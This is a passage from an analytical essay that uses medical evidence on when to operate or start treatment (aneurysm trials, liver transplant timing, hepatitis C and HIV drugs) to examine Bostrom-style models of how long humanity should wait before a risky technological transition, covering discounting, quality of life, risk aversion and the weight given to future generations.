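In the early 1990s, British and American researchers began two randomized trials to find out whether patients with small aneurysms should have surgery at once. The UK Small Aneurysm Trial enrolled 1,090 patients with aneurysms 4.0 to 5.5 cm across. The American trial, ADAM (Aneurysm Detection and Management), enrolled 1,136 patients aged 50 to 79 with aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.4 cm. Half the ADAM patients had immediate open surgery. The others had a scan every six months and had surgery only if the aneurysm reached 5.5 cm or caused symptoms (Lederle, Wilson and colleagues, 2002, *Immediate repair compared with surveillance of small abdominal aortic aneurysms*). The UK trial followed a similar plan.

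In the UK trial, 5.8 percent of patients died within 30 days of early surgery. In ADAM, the US trial, the operative death rate was 2.7 percent. Neither trial found that early surgery improved survival over an average follow-up of 4.6 years in the UK and 4.9 years in the US. According to the review *Small abdominal aortic aneurysms should we wait*, the death rate from all causes in ADAM was 21 percent higher with immediate repair. The confidence interval ran from 5 percent lower to 54 percent higher, so a small benefit from immediate repair remains possible.

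After eight years of follow-up, the UK patients who had early surgery were doing slightly better. Zepf reports in *Tips from Other Journals* that the researchers suggested more of them had quit smoking, which would have helped them whatever happened to their aneurysms. *Preoperative Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Diameter Is Associated with Long-Term Durability* notes that there was no survival advantage by 12 years.

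Early surgery didn't help in ADAM because surgery itself caused about as many deaths as it prevented by averting ruptures. The American College of Cardiology's *Aneurysm Detection and Management Veterans Affairs Cooperative Study* (2010) reports that 3.0 percent of patients died of aneurysm-related causes with immediate repair and 2.6 percent with surveillance, or about 17 deaths against 15. Eleven aneurysms ruptured in the surveillance group, or 0.6 percent a year, and seven of those patients died. Most of the other eight deaths in that group presumably followed later repairs. At ADAM's rates, an operation with a 2.7 percent death rate is as likely to kill a patient as rupture is over seven years of surveillance.

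More than 60 percent of ADAM's surveillance group still had surgery by the end of the trial. The Spanish-language commentary *Aneurismas de aorta abdominal pequeños* asks whether these patients might as well have had it at the start and avoided years of scans and anxiety. That is a reasonable argument for operating early on someone who finds the waiting very hard. The patients who benefited most from surveillance were those who avoided the operation entirely, because they died of something else first or their aneurysms never grew.

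### Why surgeons wait until 5.5 cm

Larger abdominal aortic aneurysms are more likely to rupture. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports pooled rupture rates for larger aneurysms in 1,514 patients who were unfit for open surgery.

| Diameter | Ruptures per year | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0–5.4 cm | 0.6% | ADAM surveillance group |
| 5.5–6.0 cm | 3.5% | Unfit for surgery |
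| 6.1–7.0 cm | 4.1% | Unfit for surgery |
| Over 7.0 cm | 6.3% | Unfit for surgery |

Of the 171 patients in the second group whose aneurysms ruptured, only 54 were offered urgent repair, and 58 percent of those operations were fatal, so about one in eight patients survived. A year with an aneurysm of 5.5 to 6.0 cm therefore carries roughly a 3 percent chance of dying from a rupture, about the same as the chance of dying from the operation in ADAM. Guidelines now generally recommend surveillance below 5.5 cm for men and 5.0 cm for women, who had more fatal ruptures in the UK trial.

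The two trials compared operating on abdominal aortic aneurysms early with operating at about 5.5 cm. Neither tried waiting until 6 cm, so they did not find the exact size at which rupture becomes more dangerous than open surgery, although *The – Not So – Solid 5.5 cm Threshold for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* describes them as having done so. The best threshold could be higher, and later evidence hints that it is. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death*, which covers 25,040 patients, suggests that aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm may also have a low risk of rupture.

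Aneurysm patients have a different reason to wait from the one in Binder's and Bostrom's models. In those models, the background hazard is constant, and waiting helps because the risk of the transition falls. For aneurysm patients, the operation stays about as dangerous, but the hazard of going without it rises. If neither changed, a patient who was right to wait this year would also be right to wait next year, so the choice would be between operating now and never operating.

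The operation eventually became safer with endovascular repair, in which a surgeon passes the graft up through an artery instead of opening the abdomen. *MicroRNAs and Current Concepts on the Pathogenesis of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm* gives early death rates from three trials comparing the two methods: 1.7 percent for endovascular repair against 4.7 percent for open surgery, 1.2 against 4.6 percent, and 0.5 against 3.0 percent. Patients who had put off surgery in the 1990s could benefit, though their doctors had told them to wait for other reasons.

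Aneurysm repair became less dangerous, but operating early still had little benefit because smaller aneurysms posed very little danger. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial that assigned 728 patients with aneurysms of 4 to 5 cm to early endovascular repair or surveillance. After an average of 20 months, two patients in each group had suffered a rupture or an aneurysm-related death.

### Calculating a treatment threshold

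A trial can compare two or three policies. To compare all possible policies, researchers use a Markov decision process, a model in which someone chooses an action at regular intervals, and the chance of what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. *The Optimal Timing of Living-Donor Liver Transplantation* (Alagoz, Maillart and colleagues, 2004) applies this model to patients with a willing living donor, who can choose the date of the operation, whereas other patients have to wait for an organ from someone who has died.

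The state is the patient's health, measured by the MELD score, which doctors calculate from blood tests. It runs from 6 to 40, and 40 is the sickest. Death is a further state. Each day the patient either has the transplant or waits. A day of waiting earns one day of life, after which the patient's health may change or the patient may die. A transplant earns the expected number of days of life after the operation, T(s), which depends on the patient's health s and allows for death during surgery. Leaving out a small discount for later days, the most that a patient in state s can expect is

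V(s) = max{ T(s), 1 + Σ P(s′|s) V(s′) }

where P(s′|s) is the chance of being in state s′ tomorrow after waiting today. The second term assumes that the patient will also choose well tomorrow, so the equation has to hold for all states at once. A computer can solve it by starting from a guess and recalculating until the values stop changing.

An example with made-up numbers, in years instead of days, shows how a threshold arises. Suppose a transplant gives a mildly ill patient 12 years and a severely ill one 10. A severely ill patient who waits a year has a 30 percent chance of dying. Waiting a year and then operating gives 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 years, so it is better to operate now. Each year, a mildly ill patient who waits has an 80 percent chance of staying mildly ill, an 18 percent chance of becoming severely ill and a 2 percent chance of dying. If V is the expected number of years from waiting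 until the illness is severe and then operating, V = 1 + 0.8V + 0.18 × 10, so V is 14. That is two years more than an immediate transplant gives, so the mildly ill patient should wait, even though the transplant itself will then give 10 years instead of 12.

Under this form of policy, which Alagoz and colleagues call a control limit, the patient waits while the score is below some level and has the transplant once it reaches that level. They prove that the best policy takes this form if, roughly, sicker patients are more likely to get sicker still, and worsening health reduces the benefit of waiting faster than it reduces the benefit of a transplant. They then estimated the model from national records of 28,717 patients and more detailed records of 3,009 patients in Pittsburgh. None of their 840 test cases met the conditions exactly, but the best policy was a control limit in every one.

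One of those cases is a 60-year-old woman with primary biliary cirrhosis, a chronic liver disease. With the best of ten possible donors, she should wait until her score rises above 14. With the worst, she should wait until it rises above 20, because she gains less from a poorer organ. Some patients who are offered only very poor organs do best never to have the transplant. If two patients would gain equally from a transplant, the one deteriorating faster should have it at the same score or a lower one.

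### Waiting for a better treatment

Research into new therapies is the closest medical equivalent of preparation. Shechter, Alagoz and Roberts (2010), in *Irreversible treatment decisions under consideration of the research and development pipeline*, consider patients who could have an irreversible treatment now, which would seriously reduce their quality of life, or wait in case something better reaches the market. Patients who have the treatment can't benefit from later discoveries. The paper's Markov decision process includes the uncertain arrival and effects of new therapies. In its numerical example, leaving the research pipeline out of the model can lead to treatment at the wrong time.

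Patients with hepatitis C, a virus that slowly scars the liver, faced a similar decision in the early 2010s. The standard treatment, interferon and ribavirin, typically lasted 48 weeks, could cause depression and anemia, and cured fewer than half of patients. According to *Adoption of new agents and changes in treatment patterns for hepatitis C*, only 10 to 30 percent of infected adults had received it by then. Researchers were developing antiviral pills that were expected to cure more people with far fewer side effects.

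Liu, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Brandeau (2013), in *Optimizing Patient Treatment Decisions in an Era of Rapid Technological Advances*, modeled the choice of when to accept treatment as an optimal stopping problem. They found that healthier patients should wait longer, while older and sicker patients should be more willing to accept the available treatment. A larger expected improvement justifies a longer wait, and a better existing treatment weakens the case for waiting.

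*Estimating cost-effectiveness associated with all-oral regimen for chronic hepatitis C in China* models whether patients should wait for new pills or take interferon now. Patients who could start the pills at once would gain 0.79 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs, years of life weighted by their quality) compared with interferon treatment. If they had to wait a year, the gain fell to 0.62. The researchers concluded that patients could wait up to one year for the pills but should take interferon now if the wait would be longer. That limit depends largely on the price of the pills, which cost about $10,000 more per patient. If the health gain went on shrinking by 0.17 QALYs a year, a four-year wait would still be better for health alone.

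Clinical advice followed much the same logic. *Managing HIV/hepatitis C co-infection in the era of direct acting antivirals* advised doctors to measure liver scarring first. Patients with little scarring could safely wait for newer drugs, while those with advanced scarring could have the best treatment then available. Doctors did not always follow this pattern. *Individualized Treatment of Genotype 1 Naïve Patients* reports that doctors at 22 Italian clinics deferred treatment for 190 of 587 patients, and that 41 of those 190 already had cirrhosis, the most severe scarring. Some of them may have been unable to tolerate interferon. Many patients also decided for themselves. In interviews for *Qualitative analysis of patient-centered decision attributes associated with initiating hepatitis C treatment*, people talked of waiting for "something better", and one refused to feel so ill from treatment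 for a 40 percent chance of a cure.

A better treatment did arrive in about 2014, a course of pills that cured more than nine in ten people in most trials. For someone with little scarring who had waited and then got the pills, waiting had clearly been the right choice. But *Initial uptake, time to treatment, and real-world effectiveness of all-oral direct-acting antivirals* reports that only 8.8 percent of patients in an Indiana health system had started treatment after one year, and 15 percent after two. People with cirrhosis started at 2.6 times the rate of others, and people paying for themselves at about 0.4 times the rate. In *The Lived Experience of Inequalities in the Provision of Treatment*, a patient describes waiting first for the drugs and then for access to them, knowing that the liver damage might be getting worse. A patient deciding in 2012 needed to forecast both delays, and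 could easily overlook the delay in access.

Once good drugs exist, further delay is much harder to justify. Hep, a magazine for people with liver disease, reported a simulation in which treating patients in the early stages of liver scarring added 0.73 quality-adjusted life years compared with waiting until the scarring was advanced.

HIV shows that the prospect of better drugs can also be a reason to start treatment sooner. Unlike Shechter's patients, someone who starts HIV treatment can still switch to a better drug later. Doctors once worried that starting early would use up the available drugs, because the virus can become resistant to those a patient takes. Khademi, Braithwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Should Expectations about the Rate of New Antiretroviral Drug Development*, estimated from past approvals that a new drug would appear every eight months or so. When they included these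 future drugs, the best time to start became earlier for most groups in their model. For a 40-year-old with little virus in the blood, for example, it was when the count of CD4 immune cells fell to 500 per cubic millimeter, rather than 350. The expected gain in life expectancy was mostly under 1 percent. *Impact of Early Initiation of Antiretroviral Therapy* reports that two later randomized trials found less illness and death when treatment started immediately after diagnosis, whatever the CD4 count.

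### How far the analogy goes

The medical evidence supports the general pattern in the timing models. Waiting can be right even for someone who will eventually need the operation, and the best rule is often to operate once a threshold is reached. People in greater danger should accept a riskier or less effective treatment sooner. For the same reason, the best wait is much shorter in Bostrom's model, which uses the hazard to individuals, than in Binder's.

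How much surgical risk to accept depends heavily on the disease. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison would expect to live only several more months without surgery. An aneurysm patient might instead have a 5 percent chance each year of dying from other causes and a 0.4 percent chance of dying from a rupture, which is about the rate in ADAM. If the choice is surgery now or never, Bostrom's formula, 1 − m1/m0, then gives a break-even risk of about 7 percent instead of 97 percent, because the operation removes so little of the patient's total danger. Using surgery to argue for or against an early transition therefore requires a separate estimate of how much of the existing danger a successful transition would remove.

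Surgeons also have earlier patients to learn from. They knew that open repair killed a few percent of patients, but they still needed two trials with more than 2,200 people to find out whether early surgery helped. Nobody can run such a trial for a transition that humanity makes once. When 1,000 patients have an operation with a 5 percent death rate, about 50 die and surgeons can study what went wrong, but if a transition with a 5 percent risk of killing everyone goes wrong, nobody is left to learn from it.

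Consent is simpler in medicine too. The UK trial's researchers identified 1,276 suitable patients, and 186 stayed out of the trial because they hadn't agreed to have their treatment chosen at random. People who object to a technological transition can't stay out of it. Even in medicine, models can omit risks to people other than the patient. Alagoz and colleagues leave the danger to the donor out of their calculation, although two American donors had already died.

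The hepatitis C patients' decision is the closest to the one in the timing models, since they were waiting for a safer and more effective treatment. But companies developed the pills whether or not any particular patient waited, and volunteers in clinical trials took the early risks. No volunteers can go through a crossing first. Those who choose its date may also decide how much preparation gets done, and if they wait without preparing, the crossing risk does not fall.

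## Time preference, quality of life and risk aversion

Maximizing life expectancy means valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year, a year after the crossing no more than a year now, and 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Few people have preferences like these. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one after another in the appendices to his 2026 paper. For the values he tries, the best wait in the running example stays between about four and thirteen years, though some of the changes move it in a surprising direction.

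### Discounting later years

Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value only because it comes later. It excludes the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, which the model's death rates already cover. At 3 percent, Bostrom's middle value, a year of life counts half as much if it comes 23 years later and a twentieth as much if it comes a century later. Whether to discount the lives of future generations is a separate question.

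Discounting adds ρ to both death rates in the formula for life expectancy:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−(m0+ρ)t))/(m0 + ρ) + e^(−(m0+ρ)t) (1 − p(t))/(m1 + ρ)

At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 1,400 years after a successful crossing shrink to 32.6 discounted years. The 40 years that people can expect without a crossing shrink much less, to 18.2. If the choice is now or never, the break-even risk therefore falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

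If people can choose the date, setting the derivative to zero gives the threshold

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

A higher discount rate ρ always lowers the threshold, because ρ appears only in the denominator. In the running example, a rate of 3 percent lowers the threshold from 18.6 to 15.1 percent and lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

Impatient people should wait longer in this version because a successful transition only lowers the death rate, and most of the extra years come centuries later, whereas a failed transition takes away the years that come next. Without discounting, the tenth year's gain from preparation and loss from deaths are both so large that the one year people live through while waiting hardly matters. With a 3 percent discount rate, preparation in that year adds 0.63 discounted years, death and delay subtract 1.44, and living through the year adds 0.97.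 The net gain is a small 0.16 discounted years, so the wait should continue.

Discounting lengthens the best wait much more when preparation is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is zero without discounting, 3 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, 29 years at 3 percent and 56 years at 5 percent. If the risk falls by only 0.1 percent a year, a 3 percent rate gives a wait of 142 years, which for people now alive is practically the same as never crossing. So when preparation is slow, even Bostrom's middle rate of 3 percent produces very long delays. His conclusion that discounting rarely does this unless the rate is quite high is true only when preparation is reasonably fast.

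These results also assume that the discount rate ρ is constant. Many people discount the near future far more steeply than the distant future, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom gives the example of someone who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50 percent a minute to explain this. Decision-makers who discount hyperbolically might postpone the transition when the planned date arrived, and again on the next date. With a constant rate, as without discounting, the original plan still looks best when the time comes.

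### When life after the crossing is better

Suppose a year of life after a successful crossing is k times as good as a year before it. The second term of E(t) is then k times as large, and waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

1 + (k/(m1 + ρ)) [r p(t) − (m0 + ρ)(1 − p(t))] > 0

The 1 stands for the time lived while waiting. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/k)/(m0 + ρ + r)

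Without discounting, doubling the quality of life after the transition shortens the optimal wait in the running example only from 9.4 to 9.2 years, because 1,400 years of ordinary life are already worth far more than the years before the transition. With a 3 percent discount rate, the same improvement shortens the wait from 11.3 to 6.7 years. The effect is larger because discounting has reduced the value of success to less than twice the value of never making the transition.

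Discounting can also delay the crossing or bring it forward, depending on k. A rate of 3 percent delays it by about two years when k is 1 and brings it forward by two and a half years when k is 2.

| Quality of life after success (k) | Best wait, ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now (1) | 9.4 years | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| 1.23 times as good | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
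| Twice as good | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 9.1 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Impatient people have a reason to delay the transition because they care less about the distant years that a successful one adds. They also have a reason to hurry if life will be better afterward, because they dislike waiting for the improvement. This second reason grows with the size of the improvement and disappears if life is equally good before and after, since someone who is still alive enjoys next year just as much whether or not the transition has happened.

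Bostrom describes this reversal without giving the point at which it happens. Differentiating the threshold with respect to ρ shows that discounting has no effect on the date when

k = 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

In the running example, the switching point is about 1.23. Discounting brings the crossing forward above that value and pushes it back below it. The switching point depends on how fast preparation reduces the risk. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the switching point rises to 3.4, so even people who expect life to be twice as good should wait longer if they discount. If the risk starts at 80 percent, their best wait grows from about 13 years without discounting to 27 years at a discount rate of 3 percent.

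### Why an unlimited prize still leaves a reason to wait

One might expect a good enough future to justify crossing at once at almost any risk. In the model it doesn't. As k grows without limit, the threshold approaches

(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r)

At a 3 percent rate, this is 34 percent in the running example. Someone facing a 50 percent risk should wait 3.6 years even for an infinitely good life.

A better life after success, like a longer one, increases the loss from dying before the transition and the loss from a failed transition in the same proportion. When life after success is so valuable that the years before the transition are negligible by comparison, the best time to transition maximizes the chance of reaching that life, discounted for delay. This is Binder's problem with m0 + ρ in place of the extinction hazard h. In this limit, with a 3 percent discount rate, an immediate transition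 at a 50 percent risk is best only if preparation lowers the risk by less than about 5.4 percent a year.

Nobody knows what value k should have. On the usual QALY scale, full health scores 1, so health alone could make life ten times as good only if people today scored 0.1 on average. Bostrom's k must therefore include things that health economists don't normally measure. k could also be less than 1, for instance for someone who shares Kulveit's wish to live in a world they understand and expects to lose that. If such a person thinks life after the crossing would be three-quarters as good as life now, and discounts at 3 percent, the best wait is 16.5 years. With k below about 0.56, they do best if the crossing never happens.

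### Risk aversion over length of life

Bostrom imagines a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining lifespan and tails kills them at once. It leaves life expectancy unchanged, but few people would accept it, and many would still refuse if heads also came with $10,000. One explanation is that additional years matter less to someone who can already expect many. Economists often represent this with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion:

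u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here x is the number of discounted QALYs from now on, and γ measures how cautious the person is. If γ is zero, each additional year is worth as much as the last. Bostrom's middle value is 0.26, at which doubling x multiplies utility by only 1.67. Someone with that γ would take the coin flip only if heads had at least a 60 percent chance. That threshold is the same whether the person has ten years left or a thousand, which is why this kind of risk aversion is called "relative".

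The best date is now the one that maximizes

p(t) u(x_fail) + (1 − p(t)) u(x_success)

where x_fail is what people can expect to have had by the time of a failed crossing, and x_success adds what follows a successful one. The next table compares the results with those for someone who is indifferent to risk. Both people discount at 3 percent and expect life after the crossing to be twice as good.

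| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, γ = 0 | Best wait, γ = 0.26 | Risk at crossing, γ = 0 | Risk at crossing, γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | None | 1.1 years | 20% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 24.7% | 20.6% |
| 95% | 10% | 12.8 years | 14.1 years | 24.7% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 4.4 years | 50% | 47.9% |
| 80% | 1% | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 60.9% | 58.1% |
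| 50% | 50% | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 5.3% | 4.2% |

Cautious people wait longer because they want some good years before they risk the crossing. In the running example, people whose crossing fails after 8.4 years have had 14 percent of the discounted QALYs that success would have brought, but 23 percent of the utility. This also explains why the acceptable risk now depends slightly on the starting point. Someone who starts from 95 percent has waited longer by the time of the crossing, and so has less to lose.

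The power function gives enormous weight to the first few days of x, which starts from zero today, as if nobody had lived before. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by just 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is three days. The risk is practically the same three days later, so each new calculation gives another three-day wait. Even with no preparation, the formula gives a wait of 1.7 years at a 50 percent risk, although Bostrom's table lists an immediate launch. Decision-makers can avoid endless delay by sticking to the original plan or by counting the years people have already lived.

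### How well the evidence supports γ = 0.26

Bostrom says health economists typically find that the value of life grows as a power of its length, with an exponent between 0.65 and 0.85, which means a γ between 0.15 and 0.35. He cites a 2005 paper by Bleichrodt and Pinto that fitted both power and exponential functions. He also cites *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, as evidence that the power function predicts best.

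Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues asked 977 members of the Spanish public how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in each of various states of ill health. They then asked 300 others to compare lives that combined ill health with periods of full health, and looked for the function that best predicted the second set of answers from the first. A power function with an exponent of 0.65 clearly did better than a linear or an exponential one. That exponent corresponds to a γ of 0.35, the most cautious of Bostrom's three values, which lengthens the wait in the running example from 8.4 years to 9.0.

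Later evidence suggests still more curvature. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, based on an online survey of 5,367 people, estimates an exponent of 0.415. In the running example, that would mean waiting about 10.5 years and making the transition at a risk of about 17 percent.

Respondents to these health questions chose between outcomes that they were told were certain, so their answers show how much they value later years, not how they feel about risk. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues point out that the exponent may combine attitudes to risk, time preference and the declining value of additional years. If so, Bostrom counts time preference twice, once in γ and again in ρ. With a γ of 0.35 and later life twice as good, the best wait is 12.5 years without separate discounting and 9.0 years with a 3 percent discount rate.

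Applying the estimates to very long lives is harder to defend. A power function implies that someone who would give up two years out of ten to be healthy would also give up 280 out of 1,400. Attema and Brouwer (2010), in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, describe the evidence for such constant proportions as mixed even for ordinary lifespans. In Bostrom's calculations, a 3 percent discount rate reduces the value of success to about 65 discounted QALYs, even if later life is twice as good. But this still requires extrapolation, now in the discount rate, and nobody has good evidence of how people would value their five-hundredth year if they had a real prospect of reaching it.

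As a check, Bostrom also tries an exponential utility function, u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ, which has constant absolute risk aversion. Its relative risk aversion, κx, rises with the length of life at stake. He sets κ at 0.004 to match a γ of 0.26 at 65 QALYs. The wait in the running example is then 7.4 years, a year shorter than with the power function. The two waits are this close only because discounting keeps x small. Without discounting, and with life equally good before and after the transition, the same κ gives a wait of about 25 years, compared with 11.7 for the power function.

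Much of that gap arises because Bostrom applies the utility function to the average number of years people get if the crossing succeeds or fails, rather than to each person's lifespan. After a 25-year wait, almost half the people in the model have died, but the average after a successful crossing is still more than 750 years. Under exponential utility, that is worth almost as much as 1,400 years, so the deaths barely affect the result.

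Applying exponential utility to each person's lifespan instead reduces the wait from 25 years to 9.7. Used this way, it is exactly equivalent to discounting at rate κ, here 0.4 percent a year. The same correction to the power function, with Bostrom's 3 percent rate and life after the transition twice as good, reduces the wait from 8.4 years to about 7.6. Both waits shorten because a cautious person fears dying during the wait as well as in the transition.

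## Future generations and how much they are discounted

### What delay costs if every possible life counts

In his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and every second of delay would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers around each star ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

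Bostrom concludes that crossing safely matters far more than crossing soon, even though delay loses potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay the crossing by only years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the possible lives, whereas raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds at least a hundredth. Bostrom therefore values a single percentage point at more than 10 million years of delay, and tells utilitarians to minimize existential risk. He defines existential risk to include anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, so a permanent decision not to cross could also count as an existential catastrophe.

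In the running example, losing a year of settlement matters a million times less than the 0.1 percent chance of extinction during that year, so including it leaves the best date at about 38 years. The number of stars doesn't affect the date, because it multiplies the losses from delay and failure equally.

### Discounting works like extra hazard

Now suppose that a planner discounts the future at a rate ρ and that nearly all value lies after the crossing. The value of crossing at date t is

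V(t) = e^(−(h+ρ)t) (1 − p(t))

The discount rate and the extinction hazard appear only as a sum. For choosing the date, it makes no difference whether a year's wait carries a 1 percent chance of losing the future or the planner simply cares 1 percent less about a future that starts a year later. The threshold is

p* = (h + ρ)/(h + ρ + r)

The table applies this to the running example with h at 0.1 percent. The last two columns drop the assumption that the years before the crossing are worth almost nothing, but keep the assumption that success ends the danger of extinction.

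| Discount rate (ρ) | Risk threshold | Best wait (years) | Humanity's chance of success | Best wait if a year after the crossing is worth twice a year now | Best wait if it is worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 38 | 95% | 38 | 38 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 31 | 95% | 34 | 38 |
| 1.5% | 13.2% | 13 | 86% | 19 | 39 |
| 3% | 22.7% | 7.5 | 77% | 14 | 40 |

A planner who maximizes the undiscounted life expectancy of people now alive waits 9.4 years before undergoing the transition. A planner who counts all future generations, but discounts at 3 percent, undergoes it sooner. Counting future people favors waiting longer only if the planner doesn't discount them much.

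The short waits also depend on civilization becoming much more valuable after the transition. If it is worth no more per year afterward than before, the best wait at a 3 percent discount rate is 40 years instead of 7.5, because success then adds little to the discounted value of the future.

At these rates, even an astronomically large future population can't supply the large prize. At 3 percent, a population of 10^23 that began a thousand years from now would count for about as much as today's 8 billion people continuing from now. Light takes more than 100 million years to cross the Virgo Supercluster, so settling it would take far longer than a thousand years, and even a rate of 0.1 percent would make most of that settlement worthless. A planner who discounts at a constant rate and still wants to cross early has to expect enormous benefits within decades or centuries.

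Bostrom allows that delay would still waste an enormous amount under some discounting. But discounting would greatly change how much delay a gain in safety justifies. Leaving aside the background hazard, raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent justifies up to about 20 million years of delay if the future lasts a billion years and is not discounted. With a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, it justifies up to 20 years, and at 3 percent, eight months.

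### Should later generations count for less?

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that, from an impartial standpoint, when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper founded much of the economics of saving, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination.

In 1992, Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued that none of the usual reasons for discounting is really about time. If distant effects are uncertain, planners should multiply them by their probability, which doesn't fall at a fixed rate every year. If later people will be richer, an extra dollar will do them less good, but an early death will be just as bad. People may owe more to their own children than to remote descendants, but that hardly entitles them to inflict grave harm on those descendants. Cowen and Parfit ask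 readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra wanted another helping of dessert. At a discount rate of just 1 percent, one life at the time of her death, 2,050 years ago, would be worth about 800 million lives now.

The economist William Nordhaus defends higher rates because he thinks a model should fit how people actually save and invest. His early climate models used a pure time preference of 3 percent, and the version he set against the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used 1.5 percent. He also objected to what a rate near zero implies. If a flaw in the climate system were going to cost 0.1 percent of the world's consumption every year from 2200 onward, then on the Stern Review's assumptions people today should be willing to give up 56 percent of a year's consumption to remove it.

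The argument from markets is the weaker of the two. Unborn people don't trade in markets, and the people who do are mostly deciding when to spend their own money. The climate example is harder to answer, because it shows how much people alive now can be required to sacrifice if the future isn't discounted. In the running example, 61 percent of them die before a crossing in year 38. Cowen and Parfit respond to such worries by saying that planners should directly limit any sacrifice that is too great. Discounting is a poor substitute, since it reduces the weight of future people even when helping them requires little sacrifice.

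Even someone who agrees with Nordhaus shouldn't use a market rate of return as ρ. In Ramsey's framework, the return on capital reflects pure time preference plus an allowance for growth, because richer people gain less from an extra dollar. Putting a 5 percent return into the threshold formula would bring the crossing forward to year four, partly because later people will be richer, which is no reason to care less whether they exist.

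The Stern Review's discount rate of 0.1 percent a year represents the risk that humanity won't survive, and implies a 90.5 percent chance of lasting a century. The timing model already includes this risk as h. A planner who sets h at 0.1 percent and also discounts at Stern's rate therefore counts extinction twice, and makes the transition in year 31 instead of year 38.

The double counting lowers the chance of success here by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but two related errors could have a larger effect. First, if an estimate of total extinction risk includes the danger from the new technology, using it as h counts the crossing risk twice. Second, a fixed discount rate that represents extinction risk stays the same after the crossing, even though a successful crossing is supposed to make humanity safer.

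### Giving weight to both objectives

Without discounting, the best date for people now alive is year 9.4 and the best date for humanity's survival is year 37.7, but dates in between do fairly well by both measures. Delaying the transition from year 9.4 to year 20 achieves more than three-quarters of the gain in survival that waiting until year 37.7 would, with less than a third of the loss in life expectancy.

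Someone who cares about both objectives could maximize a weighted sum:

U(t) = w V(t)/Vmax + (1 − w) E(t)/Emax

Here V is humanity's chance of success, E is the life expectancy of existing people, and w is the weight on the impersonal objective. Dividing V and E by their highest possible values, 0.954 and 910, puts them on a common scale. With equal weights, the best date is 14.5 years away, when the crossing risk is 10.9 percent.

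But the effect of equal weights depends on how each objective is scaled. Dividing each objective by its maximum makes one percentage point of survival worth 9.5 years of existing people's life expectancy. Dividing each by how much it varies between the two objectives' best dates would be just as reasonable. One point is then worth 23 years, and the best date under equal weights moves to year 19.

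A third option is to count life-years directly. Suppose success leads to a million years with 8 billion people alive at any time, and the impersonal objective gets a weight of 1 percent. One percentage point of survival probability is then worth about 100 years of life expectancy. If the future lasts a billion years, the same 1 percent weight puts the optimal date within a week of where it would be if existing people's interests had no weight.

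| How the planner combines the objectives | Life expectancy that one point of survival is worth | Best date (years from now) | Humanity's chance of success | Life expectancy of existing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | None | 9.4 | 81% | 910 years |
| Equal weights, shares of the maximum | 9.5 years | 14.5 | 88% | 881 years |
| Equal weights, shares of the gap between the best dates | 23 years | 19.3 | 92% | 823 years |
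| 1% weight on a million-year future | 101 years | 29 | 95% | 680 years |
| 1% weight on a billion-year future | 101,000 years | 37.7 | 95% | 565 years |

*Wheeling and dealing*, a paper from the Happier Lives Institute on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, describes both problems. Some theories rank actions without giving the size of the differences between them, so there may be no common unit for comparing theories. Even with a common unit, a theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false can determine their choice, because so much would be at stake if it were true. The paper's example is a donor who is about to save a child from malaria and then learns of a charity that reliably converts people to a religion, which supposedly saves them from eternal damnation. The donor thinks the religion is almost certainly false, but saving someone from an eternity in hell would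 outweigh saving any number of earthly lives.

The paper proposes bargaining instead. In a standard version, devised by John Nash, the two sides choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Changing the units in which either side's gains are measured doesn't affect the result. In the running example, if humanity would never cross without an agreement, the two sides agree to cross in 14.5 years. If it would cross today without one, they agree to cross in 12.6 years. Bargaining still requires an assumption about what happens without an agreement, but in this example that assumption affects the result less than the choice of scale it replaces.

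### Danger that remains after the crossing

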